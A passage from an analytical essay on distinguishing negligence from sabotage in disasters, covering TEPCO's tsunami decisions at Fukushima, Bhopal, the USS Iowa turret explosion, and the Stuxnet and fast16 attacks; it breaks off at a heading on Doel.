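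TEPCO had some reason to ask for a second opinion. The engineers had applied a model of an 1896 earthquake further north to Fukushima's part of the trench, and seismologists disagreed about whether this made sense. But TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or put a generator on higher ground while it waited. At Tokai, further down the coast, another company responded to a new tsunami estimate by raising the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres, and had nearly finished when a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived.

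The government panel had put the chance of a large tsunami on any particular stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or 0.2% a year. The government later estimated the cost of the accident at more than 20 trillion yen, which gives a rough expected loss of 40 billion yen a year. Even someone who gave the panel only a one-in-four chance of being right would have expected to lose 10 billion yen a year, so a wall that worked would have paid for itself within several years. TEPCO could not have known the eventual bill, but it did know that a meltdown would be ruinous.

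The same figures show why delay was tempting. The tsunami came less than three years after Muto's decision, and even if the panel was right, a delay of that length had less than a 1% chance of doing harm. Like NASA's managers, TEPCO's could expect to avoid disaster even when they decided badly.

### Collusion

Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) quotes the commission's conclusion that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO".

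Most of the "collusion" the inquiry described was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the companies' expertise. According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, the regulator had recommended some safety improvements without requiring them, and TEPCO had not made them. Both organisations wanted to keep the reactors running and avoid lawsuits, so they could help each other without any secret agreement. In 2012 parliament voted to replace the regulator and a second safety body with a more independent watchdog, as Eco-Business reported in *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*.

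The Japanese regulator also knew of American measures against attacks on nuclear plants but did not tell the power companies. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the American NRC had ordered plants to prepare for losing large parts of the site to explosions or fire. Equipment for such emergencies, such as portable pumps and spare batteries, is also useful after a flood, and the parliamentary inquiry thought that the measures might have prevented the accident.

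In its own report, TEPCO had blamed the tsunami and played down the earthquake. Scientific American reported that the inquiry suspected the earthquake had done more damage than TEPCO admitted. The suspicion was reasonable, because a freak wave was the most convenient explanation for a company that said it could not have foreseen one. But in its 2015 report the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had disabled the main safety equipment, so TEPCO was probably right on this point.

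### Foreseeable to whom?

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO could have foreseen the tsunami. Prosecutors twice declined to charge its executives, but a citizens' panel forced a trial for professional negligence causing the deaths of 44 people, most of them patients who died during or after the evacuation. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two other executives, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The prosecution had argued that they should have shut the plant down until it was safe, but the judges did not think the 2002 warning was reliable enough to require this. Katsumata died in 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro.

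TEPCO's shareholders had more success at first. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The court considered the 2002 warning scientifically reliable and thought that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the accident. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the decision, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami.

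Residents who had fled the area also sued the government. A court in Maebashi decided in 2017 that both TEPCO and the government could have foreseen the tsunami. But in 2022 the Supreme Court held that the government was not liable. It reasoned that a wall based on the 2008 estimate would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was larger than the predicted one and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented.

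The courts that ruled for the executives set a high standard for foresight, partly because closing a nuclear plant is a drastic step. Buying watertight doors is much less drastic, and a sensible owner would do it on weaker evidence. Price points out that, in general, the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. An executive can therefore make a poor decision about safety without committing a crime.

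### Useful stupidity

Functional stupidity, in which capable people stop asking questions, helps explain why such decisions can seem sensible to those who make them. In Alvesson and Spicer's account, managers first discourage doubt, perhaps by using their rank or insisting that critics be constructive. Employees then censor themselves and concentrate on the parts of the job that make sense to them. They get more done and feel more confident, but stop noticing when their assumptions no longer match the facts.

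In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended that NASA formally close the O-ring problem, although he was on the task force still trying to solve it. When Rogers asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy said that this was a mistake, but because of it the launch constraint did not come up at the final review. Another engineer wished he had done everything in his power to stop the launch, but told investigators that he was "not of that grade structure".

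The idea fits the night before the launch less well, because Boisjoly and Thompson did ask questions, forcefully, and were overruled. It may explain why so few people supported them. Supporting them was also nobody's particular job, and the Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference.

In a preface quoted in *Fukushima disaster stemmed from 'a multitude of errors and willful negligence'*, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Fukushima inquiry, called the accident "Made in Japan" and listed "our reflexive obedience; our reluctance to question authority" among its causes. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. Curtis seems right. NASA's engineers also deferred to authority, and the Japanese-owned Onagawa nuclear plant survived a tsunami of about 13 metres, although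 it was nearer the centre of the earthquake. An engineer there had insisted on building well above the sea.

### Negligence, recklessness or choice

The Fukushima inquiry described the same conduct in several ways. Dalton's *Fukushima Was 'Man-Made Disaster' Caused By Wilful Negligence, Report Finds* (2012) quotes "a multitude of errors and wilful negligence". Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes a finding that regulators and managers "deliberately postponed decisions". Yet in the summary printed in beSpacific's *Report*, the inquiry blames organisations and regulations rather than any individual's competence.

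Under the Model Penal Code, someone who knowingly runs a serious risk is reckless rather than negligent, so "wilful negligence" is close to a contradiction. Both negligence and recklessness can involve choices. Muto chose to wait for another study, and Thiokol's managers chose to recommend a launch, but nobody intended a disaster. Both cases are organisational failures by the definitions used for the fitter and the employee in the invented chemical plant.

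To tell negligence from recklessness, an investigator has to find out what the decision-makers believed, and a warning in their files is not enough to show this. Mulloy had certainly heard the warning. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told him that night that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. But Mulloy argued his case in front of engineers from three sites and gave technical reasons that he had also used for earlier flights. He probably believed them, which would make him negligent rather than reckless. Hardy's request that Thiokol put its new recommendation in writing is weak evidence of what he believed, since a manager might ask for that from habit or to protect himself.

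The case for recklessness is stronger at TEPCO. Its executives had a specific estimate of tsunami height, well above the height of their site, and the company kept it from the regulator for almost three years. TEPCO had deceived the regulator before, and in 2002 had admitted falsifying inspection records. But executives who wanted to suppress the estimate would have been unwise to send the question to outside experts, unless they intended the study to help suppress it. Their failure to take cheap precautions in the meantime is more revealing, because people who thought the estimate might be right, and were only waiting to be sure, would have had good reason to buy the doors.

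## Bhopal and the USS Iowa: organisations that blamed a saboteur

NASA and TEPCO were accused of ignoring warnings, and neither blamed an attacker, but the organisations in charge during two other disasters, both in the 1980s, did. Union Carbide, an American chemical company, said that a saboteur had caused the release of toxic gas from its Indian subsidiary's pesticide factory in Bhopal in 1984. The US Navy said that a sailor had probably blown up a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989, killing himself and 46 others. The Navy later apologised to the sailor's family, but Union Carbide was still arguing online in 2024 that the Bhopal release was sabotage.

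### Water in Tank 610

The Bhopal factory made an insecticide called Sevin. One of the ingredients was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The factory was losing money, and its owners planned to close it for good by the end of 1984. It stopped making MIC in October, but about 41 tonnes remained in storage tank 610, and the staff had to turn this into insecticide before they left.

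On the night of 2 December, between half a tonne and a tonne of water got into the tank. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's first investigation, describes what probably followed. The water reacted with the MIC and gave off heat. Because of a badly run distillation, the tank also contained far too much chloroform, which broke down in the heat and made the mixture corrosive. The mixture corroded the steel, the dissolved iron sped up further reactions, and the temperature passed 200°C.

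At 11 p.m., the pressure in the tank looked normal to the operator who had just come on shift. Soon after 12:15 a.m., it went off the gauge's scale. A safety valve opened, and for about two hours gas poured from a 30-metre stack and settled over Bhopal as people slept. The Indian government later counted 15,248 deaths and more than 550,000 injuries, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024).

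Union Carbide and the Indian government both accepted that water had caused the reaction. They disagreed about how it got into the tank.

### The hose and the missing gauge

Union Carbide did not accuse anyone at first. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* quotes the company's chairman, Warren Anderson, as saying "I can't impute malice here at all." By the end of 1985 he was telling employees that a deliberate act was the only plausible explanation. *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, a paper that Ashok Kalelkar gave at a London conference in 1988, made this claim most fully. Kalelkar worked for Arthur D. Little, a consultancy that Union Carbide had hired. He concluded "with virtual certainty" that the water had come through a hose connected directly to the tank.

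JPT's *Bhopal*, by a former Union Carbide employee who finds Kalelkar convincing, explains part of the reasoning. The designers knew that water was dangerous, so they gave the tank's pipework no drains or vents where someone could easily attach a hose. But a pressure gauge was missing after the disaster, and unscrewing it would have left an opening for one. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, lists the other clues: a hose left running, log sheets that seemed altered, and reports of a commotion during a tea break. On this account, a disgruntled worker deliberately attached the hose to spoil a batch of chemicals, without knowing that thousands of people would die. Macleod, a chemical engineer, calls the evidence circumstantial and says that everyone on shift that night disputes it.

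Kalelkar's case was strongest against the Indian government's preferred explanation. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) thought the water came from workers washing out filters more than 100 metres away. They had not fitted a slip blind, a metal plate that blocks a pipe completely. The water would have had to rise seven metres, run about 150 metres along a shared vent pipe and get past several valves. Critics argued that the hose had too little pressure and that some of the valves were closed. When investigators drilled into the lowest point of the pipe two months later, they found no water.

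Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves were open, and that hot gas from the tank could have cleared the pipe or the water could have drained through leaking joints. The filter-washing explanation is therefore still possible, but a dry pipe is more likely if no water ever went through it. The drilling lowered the odds of that explanation without raising the odds of sabotage in particular, because water could have got in by accident in other ways.

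The water may have seeped in over several weeks. Chemists reproduced the residue in Tank 610 by adding a single dose of water to MIC and chloroform, which suggests a large and fairly sudden inflow, though Macleod points out that other recipes might have given the same result. The head of CSIR, Srinivas Varadarajan, insisted that a little water and a trace of iron were enough to start the reaction. *Rethinking Bhopal*, a technical series on a campaign group's website, describes another route, reporting that a safety survey of Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, had warned three months before the disaster that cooling water could leak from a condenser into the MIC tanks. But that part of the Bhopal plant had been idle for six weeks, so a leak there explains early contamination better than it explains a sudden reaction.

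Another possibility is that a worker connected water by mistake, meaning to connect nitrogen. Union Carbide raised this itself but thought it unlikely, because the pipes were different colours and the fittings were different sizes. Macleod answers that 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars despite similar precautions.

### A clogged valve

In 2016 Kenneth Bloch, a reliability engineer, suggested an accident that would explain the missing gauge as well. In *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024), Bloch and Vaughen trace that accident to the choice of steel.

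Union Carbide's standards required stainless steel for any metal that MIC might touch, because rust turns MIC into a solid called trimer, which clogs pipes and stops valves from closing. To save money, the builders at Bhopal used ordinary carbon steel for the vent pipes and their valves. This was safe as long as a constant flow of dry nitrogen kept out damp air. But the pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks leaked, so the staff began pushing the MIC out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build pressure, they had to close the vent valve, which stopped the flow of nitrogen through the vent pipes. The pipes rusted, trimer built up inside them, and workers began washing it out with water.

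On 30 November and 1 December, staff tried and failed to pressurise Tank 610. A vent valve too clogged to close would explain this. The factory was due to shut within a month, so the operators had good reason to clean the valve. It was a Sunday night, and no maintenance crew was on duty. Workers at the plant sometimes unscrewed an instrument, such as a pressure gauge, and attached a hose to the opening. Bloch thinks they did so here and relied on a single hand valve to keep water out of the tank. That valve was made of the same steel. If it was also full of trimer, it would have felt firmly shut until the water dissolved the plug.

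Bloch's theory greatly weakens Kalelkar's evidence for sabotage. The gauge and the hose suggest that water went in at the tank, but they are almost no evidence of why. A worker who wanted to clean a valve and a worker who wanted to spoil a batch would both have unscrewed the gauge, so its removal is about as likely under either explanation. The altered logs don't separate the two either, because workers who had accidentally gassed a city would have had at least as much reason to change the records as colleagues of a saboteur. Macleod, in Loss Prevention Bulletin, thinks that Bloch's theory consigns sabotage to "the dustbin of conspiracy theories", which is too strong. Nobody has admitted to washing the valve, and Bloch inferred the state of the hand valve from that of the parts around it.

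The failure to pressurise the tank is more useful evidence because it gives an ordinary reason for someone to take a hose there that night. CSIR's report also says that workers routinely cleaned the lines around the tanks with water. Deliberately ruining a batch was not routine, so an accident at the tank seems the more likely explanation, though the evidence is too weak to support anything like Kalelkar's virtual certainty.

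The saboteur's supposed motive is weak evidence of sabotage, because many workers were probably disgruntled by December 1984. The factory was about to close, managers had cut staff and training, and in 1982 they had sacked three union leaders after protests about safety.

The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reports an argument against the sabotage theory from Varadarajan, who asked why a saboteur would know more about the danger of water than the company's employees and engineers. He said the plant's safety manuals did not mention it. A Union Carbide manual from 1978 did warn of a runaway reaction, but some of the operators on duty had recently come from other units and had not been fully trained. Such ignorance does not rule out a saboteur who expected only to spoil a batch, but it makes it easier to believe that someone washed the valve without realising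 the risk.

### Safeguards that were already out of service

The water started the accident, but several safeguards should have limited its effects. Investigators for the company and for the Indian government disagreed about the hose but listed much the same failures.

A refrigeration plant was supposed to keep the MIC at about 0°C, which would have slowed the reaction. Staff had shut it down in June, either to save money or because its pumps leaked, depending on the account. Since then the MIC had been at 15 to 20°C, and the temperature alarm no longer worked. The scrubber, a tower that neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby. The flare that should have burned off the rest was out of use because someone had removed a corroded section of pipe and not replaced it. Firefighters aimed water at the gas, but the jets did not reach the top of the stack. The tank was about 70%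 full, although the company's procedure set a limit of 50%.

Nobody claims that the saboteur caused any of these failures. Even the former employee writing in JPT, who believes there was sabotage, devotes most of his article to them. He suspects that different people took the safeguards out of service at different times, each assuming that the other safeguards still worked, and that perhaps nobody knew they were all out of service.

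According to Macleod, Union Carbide argued in 1985 that no safety system can protect against deliberate malice. The designers of Chernobyl's reactor made a similar excuse the following year. The argument is weak for Bhopal, because refrigeration slows the reaction regardless of who let the water in. A saboteur who knew the plant well could have disabled the refrigeration too, but it was already off.

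It is less certain that working safeguards would have prevented the disaster. The gas probably escaped at four or five times the rate the scrubber could handle. Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs, sociologists highly critical of the company, argue in CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power Part 3* that none of the emergency systems would have been big enough even if switched on. If they are right, better maintenance would have helped less than a better design. Union Carbide's factory at Béziers in France kept MIC in small drums and used up each one immediately, so a leak there could not have released 41 tonnes. Many of the dead might have lived if someone had told them to cover their faces with a wet cloth. The factory had never explained the danger to its neighbours, and its staff silenced the public siren soon after it started.

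### What a saboteur was worth

A finding of sabotage would have helped Union Carbide in court. Employers are usually liable for what their staff do at work, but sabotage falls outside an employee's job. Under *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868, people who keep something dangerous are liable if it escapes, unless a stranger let it out. Pearce and Tombs quote a legal analysis suggesting that an employee who enters the premises without permission could count as a stranger. They report that in the final version of the company's story, the saboteur was off duty.

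They also trace the earlier versions. In the first, careless or malicious workers had confused the water and nitrogen lines. From July 1985 the company blamed a group of Sikh extremists, whom nobody could identify except from some posters. In August 1986 it blamed a single employee, whom it did not name, and in 1988 the missing gauge became part of the story. Some revision was to be expected, since the Indian authorities had at first kept the company away from the workers and many of the records, and investigators should revise a theory as they learn more. But from the middle of 1985 the company kept alleging sabotage even as it changed the culprit, which suggests that it was more attached to that conclusion than to any of the evidence for it.

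The Los Angeles Times noted that the company pressed its claim just before a judge in New York was due to consider whether to try the victims' cases in America or India. Several lawyers thought the company was hoping to encourage a settlement.

India's government also had an interest in the explanation, because it was suing Union Carbide on behalf of the victims. Its case would be stronger if the cause was a bad design than if local workers or officials shared the blame. In December 1985 the state of Madhya Pradesh shut down a judge's inquiry into the disaster before it reported. According to a magazine article that Macleod quotes, government lawyers had feared that the inquiry's findings would reduce the compensation. Union Carbide's research director in Bhopal told the Los Angeles Times that "both sides have to say what they are saying".

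The two sides settled for $470 million in 1989, so no court tested the sabotage claim in the compensation case. In 2010 an Indian court convicted eight former managers of the subsidiary, one of whom had already died, of causing death by negligence. The convictions support the case against the factory's management but don't show who connected the hose.

### The Navy's suspect

The *Iowa*'s largest guns fired shells 16 inches across. To load a gun, the crew pushed a shell into the barrel and then used a hydraulic rammer to push in several bags of propellant. On 19 April 1989 the propellant in the centre gun of Turret 2 exploded while the breech was still open, and the blast killed everyone in the turret's gun rooms.

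That autumn the Navy announced that Clayton Hartwig, the captain of the centre gun, who had died in the explosion, had "most probably" caused it intentionally. He had supposedly put a small chemical detonator between two of the bags. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Finds Iowa Explosion Was Result of 'Suicidal Act'* reports that Hartwig had made a shipmate, Kendall Truitt, the beneficiary of a $100,000 life insurance policy. The Navy believed that the two had since drifted apart and that Hartwig was distraught. His sister denied that he had been depressed or suicidal.

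The Navy also relied on a psychological profile, which the FBI called an "equivocal death analysis". FBI analysts studied material the Navy had collected about Hartwig's life and concluded that he had caused the explosion on purpose. The House Armed Services Committee then asked a panel of psychologists to review the profile, and most of them rejected its conclusion.

A profile like this is weak evidence of sabotage, because many young men are lonely, have fallen out with a friend or have said something morbid in a letter. If one sailor in 20 looked troubled enough to fit, investigators who searched the lives of the 47 dead sailors could expect to find about two who did, even if the explosion was an accident. A profile may help detectives who already know that someone planted a bomb decide whom to interview first, but it is much less useful for deciding whether there was a bomb. The FBI's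 analysts also worked from the Navy's material, so their opinion was not independent evidence.

The turret had problems that could be identified without psychological analysis. Conahan (1990), in *Battleships*, gave the Senate the findings of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The *Iowa* had sailed with only 73% of the senior gunner's mates it should have had. The crew was loading a combination of powder and shell that nobody had properly authorised, and the man working the rammer had never done so in a live firing. Searchers found cigarette lighters on some of the dead, although the rules forbade anything in the turret that could make a spark. The Navy knew about the lighters and the unauthorised powder, but concluded that neither had caused the explosion.

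### Sandia's tests

Members of Congress did not trust the Navy's conclusion, and the GAO asked Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, to check it. Sandia started at a disadvantage because the Navy and the FBI had already examined every part of the metal band around the shell, where the Navy said it had found traces of the detonator, and the Navy could no longer find one of its most important samples.

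The Navy had set off test explosions in guns and found similar traces only when it used a detonator made of steel wool, brake fluid and calcium hypochlorite, a chlorine compound. But the test guns had not spent years at sea, so other battleship guns were a better comparison. Sandia found calcium and chlorine in another of the *Iowa*'s turrets and on two other battleships. It later tracked down the two shells that had been in the left and right guns of Turret 2, where the breeches had been closed. GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), which contains Sandia's final report, goes through each clue.

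| What the Navy found on the shell | What the Navy thought it was | What Sandia found |
|---|---|---|
| Steel wool | Part of the detonator | The same fibres on all three shells in the turret, from more than one pad |
| Calcium and chlorine | Calcium hypochlorite | Similar amounts elsewhere in the turret, and much less chlorine than a detonator left in tests |
| Glycols | Brake fluid | Ingredients of a fluid that crews used to maintain the guns and to free the jammed shell |
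| A fragment of plastic | A bag that held the detonator | No record that it came from the band, and a possible match with a cleaning cloth |

Some of the steel wool was in grooves that the explosion could not have reached, so it must have been there already. The fibres also had sharp edges, although the blast should have melted them. These results make the detonator the Navy proposed unlikely, but they do not exclude some other device that left no trace.

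Sandia also looked for an accident that could have caused the explosion. The rammer normally moved at one or two feet per second and left a gap of at least 17 inches between the bags and the shell. This time it had pushed the bags against the shell and squashed them by about an inch. The Navy agreed that the crew had rammed the bags too far, but maintained that this had not contributed to the explosion.

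Each bag was full of propellant pellets, with a pouch of easily lit black powder at one end. To bring a bag to the right weight, workers had laid a few extra pellets on their sides at the other end, called the trim layer. In hundreds of small-scale tests, Sandia found that a violent push could crack these pellets and throw off hot fragments, which lit the black powder in the next bag. Trim layers with about a dozen pellets or fewer were the most dangerous.

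Sandia's scientists were due to present this to the Senate on 25 May 1990. The day before, the Navy tried a full-scale version at its test centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and the bags unexpectedly exploded. Sandia Lab News' *How Sandia helped clear fallen sailor's name* (2026) says the Navy reopened its investigation at once and stopped firing all its 16-inch guns. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that another battleship, the *Missouri*, was already at sea with orders that would have allowed it to fire them. By blaming Hartwig, the Navy had for eight months given itself less reason to look for a fault that could have killed another crew.

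Even when someone rammed the bags too fast, an explosion was unlikely. Sandia estimated that a random set of five bags had a one in six chance of including a dangerous trim layer in the wrong place. If it did, ramming the bags at 14 feet per second had about a one in eleven chance of setting them off. The combined chance of an explosion was about one in 70, or as high as one in 16 allowing for the uncertainty in the tests.

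The one-in-70 chance of an accidental explosion at this ramming speed has to be compared with the probability of sabotage. If a beginner rams the bags this fast once in 1,000 loadings, an accidental explosion would happen about once in 70,000 loadings by a beginner. Sabotage would be the better explanation only if a sailor plants a working bomb more often than that. Nobody has measured either rate, but the Navy could not dismiss the accident just because it was improbable.

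No one knows whether the rammer moved that fast. The powder lift had not gone back down, which suggests the crew rammed the bags in a hurry, since at normal speed the operator would have had 20 or 30 seconds to lower it. But the rammer's control lever was found at a slow setting, though Sandia thought the explosion could have moved it.

Sandia therefore did not establish what caused the explosion. In 1990 it said it could neither prove nor disprove that there had been a detonator. In 1991, with the other two shells to compare, it reported "no explicit physical evidence" of one and called ramming at high speed a possible cause. The GAO wrote that Sandia "could neither confirm nor disprove" the Navy's conclusion that someone had caused the explosion deliberately.

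In October 1991 the head of the Navy, Admiral Frank Kelso, announced that there was no clear evidence against Hartwig and that the cause might never be known. He offered the family his "sincere regrets". The Los Angeles Times (1991) reports that he called the original finding a "qualified opinion" that many people had mistaken for a firm one. The finding had said "most probably", but the Navy can hardly have expected the public to remember that qualification after it accused a dead man of killing 46 shipmates.

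### Investigating oneself

The Navy investigated its own explosion, and after Dahlgren it let the same officer, Captain Joseph Miceli, run the technical inquiry again. The National Interest's *In 1989, an Explosion on the Battleship USS Iowa Killed 47 Sailors* accuses the investigators of fitting the evidence to a conclusion they had already reached. Richard Schwoebel, who led Sandia's team, was kinder. According to Naval Gazing (2017), a naval history site, his book portrays Miceli as sincere but unable to believe that the ammunition could have failed. If Schwoebel is right, the Navy's conflict of interest biased the inquiry without anyone lying, because people who are sure of their equipment look harder for a culprit than for a fault and are satisfied sooner when they find one.

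Union Carbide stood to benefit from a finding of sabotage and would probably have blamed a saboteur whether or not there was one, so its opinion is weaker evidence. Its measurements still count, and the dry pipe is evidence no matter who drilled the hole. Admissions deserve more weight when they hurt the organisation making them. For example, Union Carbide's first report listed the safeguards that had failed, and the Navy carried out the test that undermined its own theory.

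At Bhopal and on the *Iowa*, the accusers knew more about the suspect's possible motive than about his actions. The Navy's theory could be tested, because traces left by a detonator should not have been all over the turret, and an outside laboratory could check whether they were. Kalelkar's theory could not be tested this way, because water from a saboteur's hose is the same as water from a cleaner's. To tell the two apart, someone neutral would have had to interview the night shift within days, before lawyers for either side had reached them, but nobody did.

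The Navy could also act without knowing the cause. By August 1991, two months before it apologised to Hartwig's family, it had redesigned the powder bags to remove the trim layer.

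## Natanz and Doel: deliberate damage at nuclear sites

Saboteurs deliberately damaged machinery at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran and the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium, whereas Union Carbide and the US Navy alleged sabotage that neither could prove. The Belgian operator recognised the sabotage within days. At Natanz, the attackers made the damage look like the plant's usual breakdowns, and nobody discovered their method for about three years.

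### A thousand broken centrifuges

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the rarer type of uranium, which most reactors and some bombs need, from the more common type. Natanz had thousands of centrifuges, connected in groups of 164 called cascades. The centrifuges were fragile. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the IAEA who said as many as 10% could break in a year of normal use. Iran often ran them below their intended speed to reduce breakage, and had designed the plant so that staff could replace them quickly.

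The IAEA regularly inspected Iran's uranium activities, and its reports show that one production unit at Natanz declined steadily during 2009. Twelve of the unit's 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June, ten in August and six in November. By early 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18, and it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around this time.

Too many centrifuges broke at Natanz for ordinary wear to be the cause. The plant had at most 8,692 installed, so even if 10% failed each year, only about 220 would have broken in three months. A bad batch of parts could also have ruined hundreds at once. Albright and colleagues could not rule that out, but they thought it odd that Iran would build its second unit worse than its first, which was running fairly well, and that the flaws would take so long to show. The problem was also partly hidden in the inspectors' figures, because the plant as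 a whole produced enriched uranium faster that winter than before.

The main cause was probably Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another). The journalist Kim Zetter reports in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the United States and Israel created it and that a Dutch agent secretly installed it on machines in Iran in 2007. The mass breakages came later, after the attackers released a new version.

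Stuxnet interfered with the equipment that controlled the centrifuges. The version that researchers studied in 2010 would briefly change the centrifuges' speed, return it to normal and then do nothing for weeks. It also disabled warnings and showed the operators false readings. Zetter writes that the attackers wanted gradual damage that engineers could not trace, to slow the programme and gain time for negotiations. Iran would have known it was under attack if every centrifuge had been wrecked on the same day.

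This disguise would have worked less well at a more reliable plant. Centrifuges broke so often at Natanz that the staff already had an explanation for each new failure. The control systems were not connected to the internet, but Albright and colleagues thought that employees might have unknowingly carried the worm in on portable drives. Siemens had stopped selling Iran the controllers that Stuxnet attacked, so the plant's engineers could hardly ask the manufacturer to look at them. These weaknesses helped the attackers, but few organisations could have kept out two governments willing to work at it for years.

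### How researchers established intent

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010 because it had spread beyond Natanz and was crashing other computers. Engineers at Symantec, an American security company, then analysed the program and found that it attacked only if it detected particular industrial equipment. One speed in the code was almost exactly the intended running speed of Iran's centrifuges, and another was close to the speed at which they would fly apart.

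The instructions for switching off the alarms are much better evidence of intent than the broken centrifuges. A thousand failures are roughly as likely after a bad batch of parts as after a successful attack, but a bad batch would not explain the instructions. Anyone who had applied Hanlon's razor to the broken centrifuges alone would have blamed poor workmanship.

The code was not proof that Stuxnet had broken these centrifuges. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment in question, because Iran had never told the IAEA what it had installed. They also did not know whether separate safety systems would have saved some of the machines. However, the timing was consistent with a Stuxnet attack. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months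 ago".

Salehi claimed that staff had stopped the virus before it did any harm. But President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted within a week that enemies had used software to cause problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The admission is more believable than the denial because it embarrassed the government that made it.

Sabotage was also a more plausible explanation at Natanz than at most factories, even before anyone found the code. A foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with Turkish equipment that Iran used at a smaller enrichment plant on the site. An investigator who knew this should have started with much higher odds of sabotage than the 1 to 99 used for the hypothetical chemical plant.

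### How long was the delay?

In February 2011 Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports the institute's view that the attack had helped to slow the programme but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium. The Iran Times quoted the institute as suggesting that destroying centrifuges with a cyberattack might be harder than people thought. American officials thought the attack had been more effective, and in 2012 The New York Times reported internal government estimates that the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, although some experts doubted this.

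Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing, so by that measure Stuxnet caused little or no delay. But the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. Iran had installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 in routine operation, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. If Stuxnet destroyed another 1,000, it used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

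Nobody knows how well Natanz would have run without Stuxnet. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), after the attack the plant got more enriched uranium from each kilogram it processed than it had before, but by autumn 2011 this yield had fallen back to its mid-2009 level. Because the plant's performance was so erratic, it is hard to say how much of any shortfall Stuxnet caused.

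The worm may also have done harm after its discovery, because Iranian engineers now had reason to suspect sabotage whenever something broke. Up to a tenth of the machines at Natanz broke every year anyway, so engineers who suspected an attack each time would waste a great deal of effort. Outsiders suspected sabotage too. When the IAEA reported in November 2010 that enrichment at Natanz had stopped, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in the title of their *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible.

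Later sabotage at Natanz was less subtle. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion and fire in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. It also describes another explosion the following April that caused a blackout. Initial reports said the second explosion had not harmed the plant, but officials later acknowledged damage to centrifuges.

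### A fault in the calculations

Fast16, a program apparently written in 2005, changed the numbers produced by commercial software that engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. Unlike Stuxnet, it left no broken machines for people to investigate. Symantec's *Fast16* concludes that the program's targets were simulations of nuclear detonations. David Albright thinks the engineers running them were almost certainly Iranian, though he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria.

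In Zetter's account, the false results would have made a design seem to fall slightly short, so the engineers would have gone back to their calculations to correct a mistake they had not made. Repeating the calculations on another computer would not have helped, because fast16 spread to other computers on the same network. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne found a copy in 2019, but he and a colleague worked out its purpose only after they turned to AI. They published their findings in April 2026, when the program was more than 20 years old.

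It is less clear that fast16 fooled anyone. Symantec points out that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the results, and is not sure whether the results made designs look worse or better than they were. The attackers seem to have adapted fast16 to an older version of the simulation software after a newer one. This may be because the engineers suspected a bug and went back to the older version to get rid of it.

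Both programs required detailed knowledge of the target and extensive skilled work, which few adversaries could manage. Managers of most factories therefore have little reason to suspect that their breakdowns are disguised attacks. Managers of a site that a hostile government badly wants to stop have more reason. Ordinary-looking faults should not reassure them much, because well-disguised sabotage would look the same, so the appearance of the faults barely changes the odds of sabotage.

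### The open valve at Doel

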